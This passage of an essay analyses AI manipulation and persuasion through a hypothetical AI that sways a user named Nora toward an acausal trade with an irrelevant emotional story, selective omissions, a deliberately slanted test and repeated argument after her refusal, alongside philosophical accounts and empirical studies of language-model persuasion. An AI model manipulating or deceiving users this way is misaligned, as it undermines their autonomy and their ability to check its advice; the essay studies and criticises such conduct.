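Philosophers also disagree about whose standards should apply. Noggle's 1996 paper uses the influencer's own standards, so people who pass on their honest errors aren't manipulators. That seems right for a friend who gives wrong directions, but it also makes an AI's confidence in the deal a defence against the charge of manipulation. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, on which manipulators intentionally use non-rational means that in fact make the target's deliberation worse. To apply an objective standard to Nora's final decision, the judge has to know whether the trade was a good one, and no later event will show that. Judging the steps is much easier, because the judge can see that the gardener's feelings are irrelevant to whether *p* − *q* is greater than one third without settling whether it is.

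Focusing on the steps also protects people who accept the trade for good reasons. A judge who believes in causal decision theory will think that everyone who accepts is making a mistake, and may conclude that the AI manipulated them all. The writer Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about a book by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She suggested that they saw manipulation in sales practices mainly because poorer people were buying things the economists thought irrational to buy.

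### The right decision for the wrong reason

In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The second closely fits Nora's case. If the AI is right, the trade will probably lead to more forests, which is a good reason for Nora to accept it. But she accepts because of the gardener, as the AI planned.

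One reason this matters, even if she makes the right decision, is that she may not change her mind when she should. Suppose the deal has the same figures as the forest-lovers' trade, and the AI later discovers that *p* − *q* is only one tenth, which makes the trade a loss. If Nora had agreed for the sake of the forests, she would withdraw on learning this. But the discovery has nothing to do with the gardener, so she may well carry on.

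Another answer is that Nora's agreement provides no check on the AI. When people agree to a deal after assessing it, their agreement is some evidence that the deal is good, because they might have spotted a flaw and refused. But the gardener story would have persuaded Nora just as well to accept a trade that wasted her resources. A judge could therefore ask whether the AI's method would have got her to accept a bad deal too. A clever but faulty explanation of *p* − *q* might also have fooled her, but she, or a friend who knows the subject, could at least have looked for the fault in it.

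Gorin reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He argues that manipulation fails to track reasons, and that when it leads people to do something they have good reason to do, this is partly luck. In one of his cases, someone plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months, and spends those months giving sensible advice and sound arguments to win the friend's trust. The friend ends up with beliefs that an ideally informed person would hold. Yet if the friend later found the plan in the liar's journal, they could reasonably feel manipulated by everything the liar had said, including the sound arguments. So an AI can't show that it has avoided manipulation just by producing a transcript full of good arguments.

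Nora's AI cares about her reasons, whereas the liar cares whether the friend's new beliefs are reasonable only as a way to win trust. Gorin calls the AI's kind of conduct paternalistic manipulation. The manipulator wants people to do something because they have good reason to do it, but chooses the means only because they will work. Gorin discusses a doctor who uses a framing effect to get a frantic patient to make the choice she would have made with a clear head. The doctor comes very close to acting on the wish of the patient's extrapolated self, but Gorin still treats this as manipulation.

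He also describes a behavioural difference that a judge could look for. Someone honestly trying to persuade a friend will normally stop on realising halfway through that the argument is unsound, even if the friend hasn't noticed. A paternalistic manipulator will stop only on learning that the friend has no good reason to do what the manipulator is urging. The AI told the story knowing from the beginning that the gardener had no bearing on the trade.

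Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, describes the fault as a kind of negligence, in which manipulators choose their method because it gets results and don't care whether it reveals reasons to the other person. He compares this to what Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Klenk also imagines a version of *Othello* in which Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago had brought him to it. The AI is negligent in Klenk's sense if it ranked its thousands of stories only by how likely they were to win agreement. The account may be too broad, though. People flirt when they ask someone out because flirting works, and Barnhill thinks this needn't be manipulative.

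All of these accounts depend on knowing what a person's reasons are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a problem for Gorin, Hanna and Renzo, since philosophers distinguish objective reasons, subjective reasons, moral reasons and several others. The problem affects acausal trade because experts disagree about whether anyone has a reason to take part. But a judge can often tell whether a consideration would be relevant if the AI were right about the trade. Suppose the AI had instead told Nora a story about a forest on a distant world. It describes the light under the trees and the animals that live there, and she realises that she cares whether such a place exists, even though she'll never see it. The forest story is as vivid as the gardener story, and the AI may be as sure of its effect, but the forest story shows Nora something she stands to gain. Gorin accepts that an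 emotion can enable someone to recognise a reason, and that it then works as part of their rational capacities. Nora would still need to learn how likely the forest is, so the story could only begin an honest case for the trade.

One might object that this standard is too high, since people often do the right thing for poor reasons. A doctor may be delighted when a patient gives up smoking just to impress a new girlfriend, but the doctor didn't supply that reason. On Renzo's definition, manipulation requires intentional interference, so an AI doesn't manipulate someone merely by accepting their agreement when they have a poor reason for giving it. It might still have a duty to correct them, particularly if it can see that they have misunderstood what they are agreeing to.

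Gorin regards manipulation as generally wrong *pro tanto*, which means that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. In one of his examples, someone needs a loan within minutes, and a friend would gladly lend the money if there were time to explain. It may then be permissible to get the money by playing on one of the friend's compulsions. In another, the friend is too depressed to respond to reasons today but will be able to tomorrow, and the borrower can wait. Gorin thinks the borrower probably should. Nora's position is more like the depressed friend's, except that she can respond to reasons now and only needs time to learn. The delay may reduce what the trade achieves, but nobody faces an emergency.

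### Keeping someone to their own resolution

Manipulation is easiest to defend when it helps people do what they have already decided to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, and many people would say he did the right thing. Still, it would have been better to help her without manipulation. One explanation is that he briefly undermined her autonomy to protect it for longer.

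Renzo thinks manipulation is still a problem when the manipulator means well. On his view, manipulating people into achieving their own goals still imposes an end on them. The manipulator's end is that they succeed, which leaves them no freedom to decide whether and how to pursue those goals.

Nora's refusal of the trade differs from Tonya's temptation in two ways, which weakens any comparison an AI might draw between itself and Irving. First, Tonya really made her decision. She can remember making it, and can tell Irving if she has changed her mind. Nora has never decided to accept the trade. The AI has only predicted that her extrapolated self would accept it, after a great deal of learning that Nora hasn't done. Second, Tonya presumably still believes that she should stay away, so going back would be a lapse by her own standards. Nora thinks the trade is pointless, so she is acting on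 her own judgement when she refuses it. Irving could at least reply to Renzo that Tonya chose the goal herself, but the AI can't say that about Nora.

The comparison works better for the woman who finds the trade creepy and wishes she didn't. Suppose she tells the AI that she doesn't want to decide based on a shudder, and asks it to make her look at the argument. She has made a resolution of her own. If she keeps changing the subject, the AI could remind her of it, or even tease her a little. But she resolved to decide based on the argument, not to accept. If the AI told her the gardener story, she would be deciding out of pity instead of unease, and the AI would have helped her break her resolution.

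An AI could also manufacture a resolution. It might catch Nora in a generous mood, get her to promise to accept the trade, and then hold her to the promise after the mood has passed. A judge would have to examine how the AI got the promise, just as they would for any other yes.

### Doing without a definition

Every definition so far has faced awkward cases, and some philosophers have concluded that manipulation has no definition. Shlomo Cohen argues in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025) that people recognise it by its resemblance to clear examples. He thinks the central idea is the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. The metaphor fits an influence better the more of certain features it has, though no particular set is required. The influencer may intend to work on people in this way, get into their heads, exploit their vulnerabilities, hide something from them,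 affect them in ways they don't want, or depart from what people would expect in the situation.

Nora's AI does badly on this list. It predicted her reactions in detail, exploited her compassion, and didn't tell her how it had chosen the story. People expect moving stories from a novelist, but not from whoever manages their money and is proposing to give some of it away. It is less clear whether she wanted the effect. Her extrapolated self might be glad of the result, but Nora herself might be furious if she found out. A judge could weigh all this and conclude that the case was fairly close to the clear examples of manipulation, but Cohen denies that there is a sharp line between manipulation and rational persuasion.

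He also doesn't think that calling something manipulation settles whether it is wrong. He counts it as manipulation to use non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities so that a social occasion goes smoothly, but he sees nothing bad in that. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation isn't wrong even *pro tanto*, because not every case involves deception, exploitation, disrespect for autonomy or any other feature that would make it wrong. A judge who agrees with him still has to say what was wrong with telling Nora about the gardener.

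In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. Most philosophers, she notes, think they can explain what is wrong with manipulation without mentioning any other wrong. On her view, a judge who showed that the story had a bad effect on Nora's deliberation would still have to find a right that the AI had violated. One candidate is a right to a straight account of any proposal from an agent that manages one's resources. A novelist has no such duty to readers, which would explain why the same story would be harmless in a book.

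Gibert has to identify a right violated in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and there must be independent grounds for believing in each right. Saying that Nora has a right not to be swayed by irrelevant stories only restates the complaint. The right to a straight account has better support, because people would expect one from an accountant or a trustee even if nobody had ever worried about manipulation.

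### An AI that may have no intentions

So far we have assumed that the AI has beliefs and aims. Real systems may not have them, at least not in the sense that people do, which matters because most accounts of manipulation mention the manipulator's intentions. Jongepier and Klenk cite Marcia Baron's example of a very odd apology, in which someone says they are sorry for manipulating a friend but didn't mean to and didn't realise they were doing it. But Baron thinks it is enough that manipulators aim to get others to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it, even if they are unaware of this aim. Kate Manne goes further with the case of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her and so makes them feel guilty. Manne thinks Joan manipulates them, even though she doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty.

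Suppose that Nora's AI has no intentions. Its developers rewarded it in training whenever people accepted a proposal, so it produces gardener stories. By Renzo's definition it can't have manipulated Nora, because it didn't do anything intentionally. Noggle's 1996 account implies the same, since the system has no view of the ideals it could lead her away from. It would be strange if this made the system safer to listen to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses. One could drop the requirement of intention, or say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. One could also blame the designers for not taking enough care, even if they never meant the system to manipulate anyone.

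Klenk starts with the person being influenced. He proposes that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello would have the same complaint if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. But if Othello came to suspect Desdemona because of a bad dream, his behaviour would be tragic but not manipulated. On this view, a judge can find that Nora is a victim of manipulation without deciding whether the AI has a mind. The judge must still say what injustice she suffered, which requires an account of what the AI or its developers owed her, much as Gibert's view does.

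Researchers who study language models have met the same problem. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion and deception by these models, Jones and Bergen (2024) describe two ways to handle it. The first is to leave out mental terms, for example by calling any output deceptive if it is false or leads people to false beliefs. But this makes it hard to distinguish random errors from misleading output that varies with what the system gains by it. The second is to define intent by how the system behaves and how its developers trained it. A model may produce persuasive text because it learned from examples of persuasion, because training rewarded it for persuading people, or because someone instructed it to.

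With this approach, a judge can apply Gorin's question about unsound arguments to a system that may have no intentions. Testers could give the system both good trades and trades with serious known flaws, and see whether it presents them differently. They could also give it simulated listeners who respond equally well to an irrelevant story and a relevant explanation, and see which it uses. If it tells the gardener story for good and bad trades alike, its influence doesn't track reasons, and Nora's yes is not evidence that her trade was good.

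## Checking persuasion that uses only true statements

Suppose the AI drops the story about the gardener and every other irrelevant story. It tells Nora only true things and uses only arguments it believes are sound. She could check every sentence and find nothing false, but she might still object to what the AI left out or to its arguing when she wanted it to stop.

### Leaving out a true point

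The AI thinks causal decision theorists are wrong to reject the trade. It also expects that Nora, who is new to the subject, would be so impressed by them that she would give up on the argument. So it teaches her about similar reasoners and never mentions that anyone disagrees.

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) calls this rational manipulation. In his example, Anna defends a strongly pro-choice view of abortion to Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him wary of her view, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks they would lead him into error.

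Breakey's definition has five conditions. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim, and sincerely believes that it is true and justified. The persuader also knows a fact that the hearer might take as important evidence against the claim, and deliberately omits it for fear that it will mislead the hearer. Finally, the hearer has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Much ordinary omission falls outside the definition. Persuaders don't have to search their memories for every awkward fact, and they may put their best points first. If time is short, they may leave out objections they consider weak. But Breakey thinks lack of time is no longer an excuse in long or repeated discussions, and Nora's AI can talk to her every day. Mentioning causal decision theory once in small print wouldn't excuse the AI either, if the AI put it there so that she wouldn't notice.

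Whether the AI meets the last condition depends on what Nora thinks it is doing. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers know that a salesperson will talk up the product, so they can discount what they hear and look elsewhere. Breakey finds it harder to say what people should expect from a doctor who wants a patient to accept a treatment but must also obtain informed consent, or from a best friend who sells cars. An AI that manages people's property while recommending a deal to them is in a similar position. If it told Nora that it would argue for only one side, it would no longer be engaging in rational manipulation, but the warning wouldn't help her much if she had nobody else to ask about distant civilizations.

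Breakey concludes that rational manipulation is usually wrong. Nora agreed to weigh the evidence in a conversation, but not to let the AI remove some of it first. The AI couldn't tell her what it was doing without spoiling the effect, so it fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test". It also replaced her reasoning with its own, which makes her choice less fully her own. These objections hold even if the AI is right about the trade.

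The AI may also be wrong, and withholding evidence makes that harder to discover. Breakey points out that a persuader who hides the case against a belief makes the hearer less able to question it. This is a serious problem in an acausal trade, where only argument can correct a mistake. Nora's new belief is also fragile, because if a neighbour tells her next year about causal decision theory, she will have no answer ready and will wonder what else the AI left out.

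The philosopher Stephen John, whose argument Breakey discusses at length, defends withholding information in some cases. In the "Climategate" controversy, evidence of how climate scientists worked made some people doubt global warming. John argues that their practices were normal, and that the public misread them because it has an idealised picture of science. He concludes that experts may hide such things when openness would leave people with worse beliefs. Breakey replies that this treats people's beliefs as things to manage. Lawyers also keep secrets, but the public knows this and the law regulates it, whereas John's experts would be hiding things without anyone's agreement. Breakey allows that withholding might be justifiable in rare and urgent cases with very high stakes. The trade does not seem to be one of them, since Nora has time to hear the objection and the AI's answer to it.

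A course in decision theory still has to teach some ideas before others. The AI might leave causal decision theory until the fifth week because students find it confusing in the first. That seems fine if the AI teaches it before asking them for a decision.

### Choosing which mistakes to correct

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that someone can manipulate another person using only reasons. In one of his cases, Jacques believes that if God did not exist, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself.

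James may not have said anything false, and he relied on his cousin Jacques's ability to reason. But he chose which of Jacques's beliefs to challenge. He could have questioned the belief that a life without God is not worth living, and he left it alone because he needed it. Nora's AI could be selective in the same way. Suppose she wrongly believes that the trade would take half of the community's resources and that the distant people will one day send pictures of their forests. If the AI corrects only the first belief, everything it says is true, but she accepts the trade partly because of the second.

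In another of Gorin's cases, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming. She knows she can't win on that issue, so she adopts whatever other policies are popular and argues for them persuasively. These happen to be the right policies, and people vote for her because of them. Once elected, she pushes through environmental measures that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she manipulated them, although they had good reasons for supporting her platform. One could reply that the arguments were fine and the fault lay in hiding her priorities. Similarly, if an AI's developer earned a fee for each acceptance, Nora would want to know about it even if the AI gave her a complete and balanced account of the trade.

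Selection is harder to notice when a persuader deals with many people separately. Thomas Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead an audience even if the communicator uses only rational persuasion. The AI could tell cautious people how small the cost is and tell people who love forests how large the benefit might be. Each of the 500 would get a true but incomplete account. They could discover this by comparing what the AI told them, if they thought to do so.

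### A slanted test that hides nothing

Requiring the AI to disclose everything it finds doesn't fully solve the problem, because the AI may still choose what to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a persuader can gain from that choice, even when the hearer is perfectly rational and knows what the persuader is doing. In its example, a prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report every result to the judge. The numbers in that example also work for a vote on a deal.

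A voter thinks a deal has a 0.3 probability of being good. She values accepting a good deal and refusing a bad one equally, so she will accept if the probability reaches 0.5. The AI also puts the probability at 0.3, but wants her to accept whether or not the deal is good. It commits to a test, tells her exactly how the test works, and will report the result whatever it is. The result is always "favourable" if the deal is good; if the deal is bad, it is "favourable" with probability 3/7 and "unfavourable" otherwise. For example, the AI might send its argument to a panel of reviewers who approve every sound argument and overlook a fatal flaw three times in seven.

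Imagine 100 such deals, of which 30 are good and 70 are bad. All 30 good deals get a favourable result, and so do 3/7 of the 70 bad ones, which is another 30. A favourable result therefore appears 60 times, and half of those deals are good. By Bayes' rule, which says how a rational person revises a probability in the light of evidence:

P(good | favourable) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

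That is just enough for her to accept. She accepts 60% of the time, although she knows that only 30% of such deals are good and that the AI designed the test to get as many acceptances as possible. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the persuader wants. If she needed a little more, the AI could lower 3/7 to 0.42, and she would still accept about 59% of the time.)

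The AI can't get her to accept more than 60% of the time. Before she hears the result, the average of the probabilities she might end up with has to equal the 0.3 she started with. Here she ends up at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, which averages 0.3. If she accepted a fraction *x* of the time, and needed a probability of at least 0.5 each time, the average would be at least 0.5*x*, so *x* can't exceed 0.6. The best test for the AI makes her certain that the deal is bad whenever she refuses and barely willing whenever she accepts.

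The table shows her results over 100 deals with different tests. In the last row, she has announced that she will accept only at a probability of 0.9, and the AI has chosen its best test given that rule.

| Test | Deals she accepts | Good deals among them | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The AI's test | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| A test that always reveals the truth | 30 | 30 | 100 |
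| The AI's best test if she insists on 0.9 | 33 | 30 | 97 |

With the AI's test, she decides correctly 70 times in 100, the same as if she had ignored the AI and refused every deal. The test doesn't help her on average, but she now accepts 60 deals instead of none. She can protect herself by demanding more certainty than her own interests seem to require. If she can convince the AI that she will accept only when the probability of a good deal is at least 0.9, its best test approves only one bad deal in 21. But the rule is hard to keep, because once a favourable result puts that probability at 0.6, accepting is the better choice for her.

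This AI would pass Breakey's sunlight test, because it has told the voter how its own test works and why it chose that test, and has suppressed nothing. A judge would have to ask whether a more informative test was available and, if so, why the AI didn't use it.

The example depends on the AI being unable to hide or change a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is often realistic. American law requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that helps the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the outcome is the same if the persuader can conceal results but not fake them, as long as the hearer knows which test the persuader ran. But in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, the political scientist Andrew Little (2023) argues that such models explain few real cases of political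 persuasion, and that full commitment is implausible in most conversations between people. It may be more plausible for an AI whose testing procedure is fixed in software that outsiders can inspect.

In acausal trade, it is also hard to know how often the reviewers miss a flaw. The voter relied on a rate of three times in seven. Someone could estimate that rate by planting errors in arguments and counting how many the reviewers catch, but nobody can check the estimate against the results of past trades. The reviewers may also be worse at spotting flaws in reasoning about distant civilizations than at spotting the planted errors. A voter who overestimates how many flaws they catch will do worse than the figures in the table.

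The AI also benefits because the voter has to say yes or no. A rise in her confidence from 0.49 to 0.5 changes her answer to yes, while a fall from 0.3 to 0 leaves it at no. Little considers hearers who can respond by degrees. If each voter could contribute a share of some maximum equal to her probability that the deal is good, the average contribution would be 30% of the maximum whatever test the AI chose. An AI that wanted only the largest total would therefore gain nothing by slanting the test.

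### A persuader that shares the hearer's payoffs

The AI in that example aims for acceptances, while Nora's AI aims for the right outcome for her. A persuader who gains only when the voter decides correctly would choose the test that always reveals the truth, and the voter would be right 100 times out of 100. Little models mixed motives by giving the persuader a weight of *b* on getting the hearer to act as it wishes and 1 − *b* on the hearer deciding well. If the deal is bad, a false report that wins acceptance is worth *b* to the persuader, and an honest one is worth 1 − *b*. The persuader therefore does at least as well by being honest as long as *b* is no more than one half.

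However, good intentions are less reassuring when the AI and the voter disagree about how likely the deal is to be good. Suppose the AI puts the probability at 0.9 and the voter still puts it at 0.3. The AI would gladly use a perfect test, but suppose the best one available is right only 80% of the time, whether the deal is good or bad. The voter would sensibly follow that test. The AI would expect her to decide correctly 80% of the time if she did, and 90% of the time if she simply accepted the deal. An unfavourable result would then look to the AI like true but misleading evidence, and because it cared about her, it would be tempted to choose a test that produced fewer of them.

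This is close to Nora's situation. There is no perfect test of an acausal trade, and the AI is more confident than she is. Even if the AI were shown to share her goals, it might not have given her a fair picture. A judge would also want to know whether its confidence was justified, and whether someone who began with her doubts would have considered its choice of evidence fair.

### When silence gives the persuader away

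Sometimes a suspicious hearer can force a persuader to tell her everything. Suppose the AI already knows how good the deal is. It can't lie, but it can either prove what it knows or say nothing. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied persuasion games like this in 1986, and Little explains the reasoning with a simple example.

The deal has a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and the hearer acts on her best estimate of it. Suppose the AI discloses scores of 0.5 or more and otherwise keeps quiet. A rational hearer who is told nothing will infer that the score is below 0.5 and estimate it at 0.25. But then the AI does better by disclosing any score above 0.25, such as 0.4, because it is higher than she would otherwise assume. Once the AI discloses those scores too, she will estimate the score at 0.125 when the AI is silent, so it does better by also disclosing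 scores between 0.125 and 0.25. This continues until the AI discloses every score and the hearer takes silence to mean a score of 0.

Nora could use this reasoning by telling the AI, "Show me your estimate of *p* − *q* and how you got it, or I'll assume it's zero." If the AI is trying to get her to accept and its estimate is better than zero, it should show her. This works only if she knows which decision the AI is trying to get her to make, can check what it shows her, and knows that it has an estimate.

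The argument weakens quickly if the hearer is unsure whether the AI has anything to disclose. In the example with scores, suppose that the AI has an even chance of not knowing the score and can't prove its ignorance. It might then be silent because it doesn't know, so a rational hearer can't assume the worst. By the same reasoning as before, she will assume a score of about 0.41 when the AI says nothing, so an AI that does know the score can hide anything lower.

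Nora's difficulty with causal decision theory is worse because she doesn't know there is a question for the AI to answer. If she has never heard that anyone rejects the argument about similar reasoners, she can't notice that the AI hasn't mentioned the disagreement. Breakey makes this point against the idea that hearers are responsible for seeking out the other side. People could usually discover a lie too if they looked hard enough, but we don't excuse liars for that reason.

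Nora could ask a general question, such as "Have you left out anything that I would want to know?" If it has, an AI that never lies must tell her what it left out, admit that it left something out, or refuse to answer, and a refusal would be revealing. The question is well worth asking, but a truthful AI could answer with 400 pages and put the important objection on page 312. Nora could also assume that there is always some devastating objection she hasn't heard, but then she would turn down every deal, including the good ones. An advocate for refusing could tell her which objections to ask about.

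Being sceptical also doesn't give Nora evidence that nobody gathered. If the AI sent its argument to the lenient panel, she can insist on hearing the panel's decision, but she still won't know what a stricter panel would have said. She would have to choose the reviewers herself, or refuse to decide until the AI had consulted better ones.

### Reasons that intrude

Suppose Nora has heard the best objections to the trade and the AI has chosen its evidence fairly. The AI could still wrong her by giving her more reasons than she wants, or by giving them at the wrong time. This may seem odd, because people usually think of offering reasons as the respectful way to change someone's mind.

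The philosopher George Tsai challenged that view in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014). Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, describes his main example. Claire has a month to choose between offers from law schools and from PhD programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, wants her to choose law and doubts that she will think it through properly. That same evening he gives her income statistics, placement data and much else. He makes his preference plain and isn't open to changing his mind.

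Peter's information may be accurate and useful, but on Tsai's account he still treats Claire paternalistically, because he acts out of distrust in her ability to gather and weigh the evidence herself, conveys that distrust to her, and intrudes on her deliberation before she has had a chance to engage with the reasons on her own. Tsai argues that in some decisions it matters that the choice is one's own as well as that it is right. If Claire had been about to look up the salaries herself, her father has taken away her chance to do so on her own.

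Galley accepts that Peter behaves badly but doubts that Tsai's conditions explain why. All persuasion involves a little distrust, since nobody argues with someone they trust completely to get the matter right. Peter's distrust is excessive, and he could have shown less by mentioning one article Claire might have missed, or by admitting he might be wrong. Above all, he could have listened to her. Galley thinks offering reasons while refusing to consider any in return fails to treat the other person as a rational equal.

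Galley adds that staying silent can be paternalistic too. David, a professor who lectures on vaccine misinformation, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has good arguments, which he is about to present to an academic audience, but he decides that she can't follow them and says nothing. Galley objects that David has dismissed her. An AI would insult Nora in the same way if it decided in advance that she could never understand decision theory and so didn't try to explain it. So the AI can't avoid criticism simply by saying less.

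Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can be objectionable, but argues that the central wrong is going against the person's will, not undermining the value of their life. On this view, the AI has to find out whether Nora wants to hear more, but it doesn't have to work out how much her life gains from her reaching a decision unaided. If Claire had asked her father for every statistic he could find, his evening of salary data would be much easier to defend.

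*Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?* (Bondy, 2024) defends rational persuasion against the charge of paternalism. Bondy argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, which means roughly that it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve their beliefs. He also argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. Peter's refusal to listen makes this plausible. If Bondy is right, the example shows only that people can give reasons badly, not that rational persuasion itself is paternalistic. But that defence is little help to a judge who can't tell whether an AI has met the ideal.

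### Arguing after a considered refusal

Suppose Nora finishes the course. She can explain why *p* − *q* matters and what causal decision theorists say about it. She decides that she doesn't want to spend the community's resources on a correlation, and she tells the AI. A week later it comes back with a new, sound argument, and a week after that with another.

Tsai's account only partly applies here. The AI shows that it distrusts Nora's judgement, but it isn't stopping her from thinking for herself, since she has already done so. If anything, the distrust is more insulting now that she has decided, because the AI is treating her as someone who has made a mistake rather than someone who might. Galley distinguishes distrust of a person's will from distrust of their judgement. A family who confront an alcoholic about his drinking doubt that he will look after himself, but they show that they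 think he can recognise the truth by giving him reasons. The AI's first explanation showed Nora similar respect. Its twentieth is harder to see that way, because she has already shown that she understands the case and can judge it.

Davis's view gives a clearer answer. If Nora has said that she doesn't want to discuss the trade any more, further argument is contrary to her will, however good it is. If she has only refused the trade, she may not mind talking about it, and might even enjoy the argument. The AI can ask her once which it is, and should accept her answer.

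Nora could also ask the AI to report corrections and new evidence but not new presentations of the old case. If the AI discovers that it gave her the wrong figure for *p* − *q*, it should probably tell her, because she based her decision on what it said. That reason doesn't apply to a better way of putting an argument she has already understood. An AI could keep the conversation going by describing almost anything as new evidence, so someone would have to check that it was following her instruction.

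Bondy's defence of rational persuasion doesn't help a persistent AI much either, because someone who exchanges reasons with another person has to be willing to learn from them. Nora's refusal after months of study may be evidence against the trade. If nothing she says could lower the AI's confidence in the trade, the AI is in Peter's position.

Persistence also makes her eventual agreement less informative. Suppose the trade is bad, and each conversation has a one in ten chance of persuading her to accept it anyway, perhaps because she is tired that day or misses a flaw. If the chances are independent, she has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of accepting at some point in 20 conversations. Even if every conversation is honest and balanced, the process is slanted toward acceptance, because the AI returns after each refusal but stops once she accepts. A judge could check whether the AI has ever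 gone back to someone who said yes and offered them the best new argument for saying no.

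## Allowing for a persuader far more capable than its audience

Suppose the AI tells Nora only true things, gives her the best objections to the trade, and stops when she asks it to. It still knows far more than she does, argues better, and can predict how she will respond to almost anything it says. Even if the AI is scrupulous, this advantage might be so large that her agreement means little. That depends partly on how easily people change their minds, which researchers have measured in large experiments with real AI systems.

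### Persuasion in short conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds, then rated the statement again. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

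The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts. Telling a model to focus on information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. An AI that searches for the one story Nora can't resist therefore doesn't represent how these systems persuade very well.

But the facts were often wrong, and changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling another model to invent evidence didn't make it any more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to keep producing facts runs short of true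 ones.

It was unclear for some time whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found no significant difference overall, but many human persuaders in early studies had little reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested human persuaders who were paid to succeed. In its main experiment, with 1,242 people, some participants earned money for answering two-choice quiz questions correctly. Others earned money for persuading them to choose a particular answer, which was right for some questions and wrong for others. The quiz takers went along with human persuaders 59.9% of the time and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time. People who took the quiz alone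 got 70.2% right, compared with 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

Professional persuaders have since done no better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points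 to a level too small to detect.

AI can also change firmly held beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed, and had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's ratings are spread) in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, which is unusually large for such beliefs. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports new experiments with 2,193 Americans that removed possible causes one at a time to find out why. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100, but when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. In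 another study, 2,500 people wrote about political issues with a biased AI assistant. They moved towards the AI's position even when the researchers had told them about the bias, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*.

An AI can change people's minds without giving them good evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for and against conspiracy theories. The 3,996 participants each picked a theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued for it. Participants responded to what looked like evidence, and invented evidence often looked good enough to persuade them.

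### Moral views

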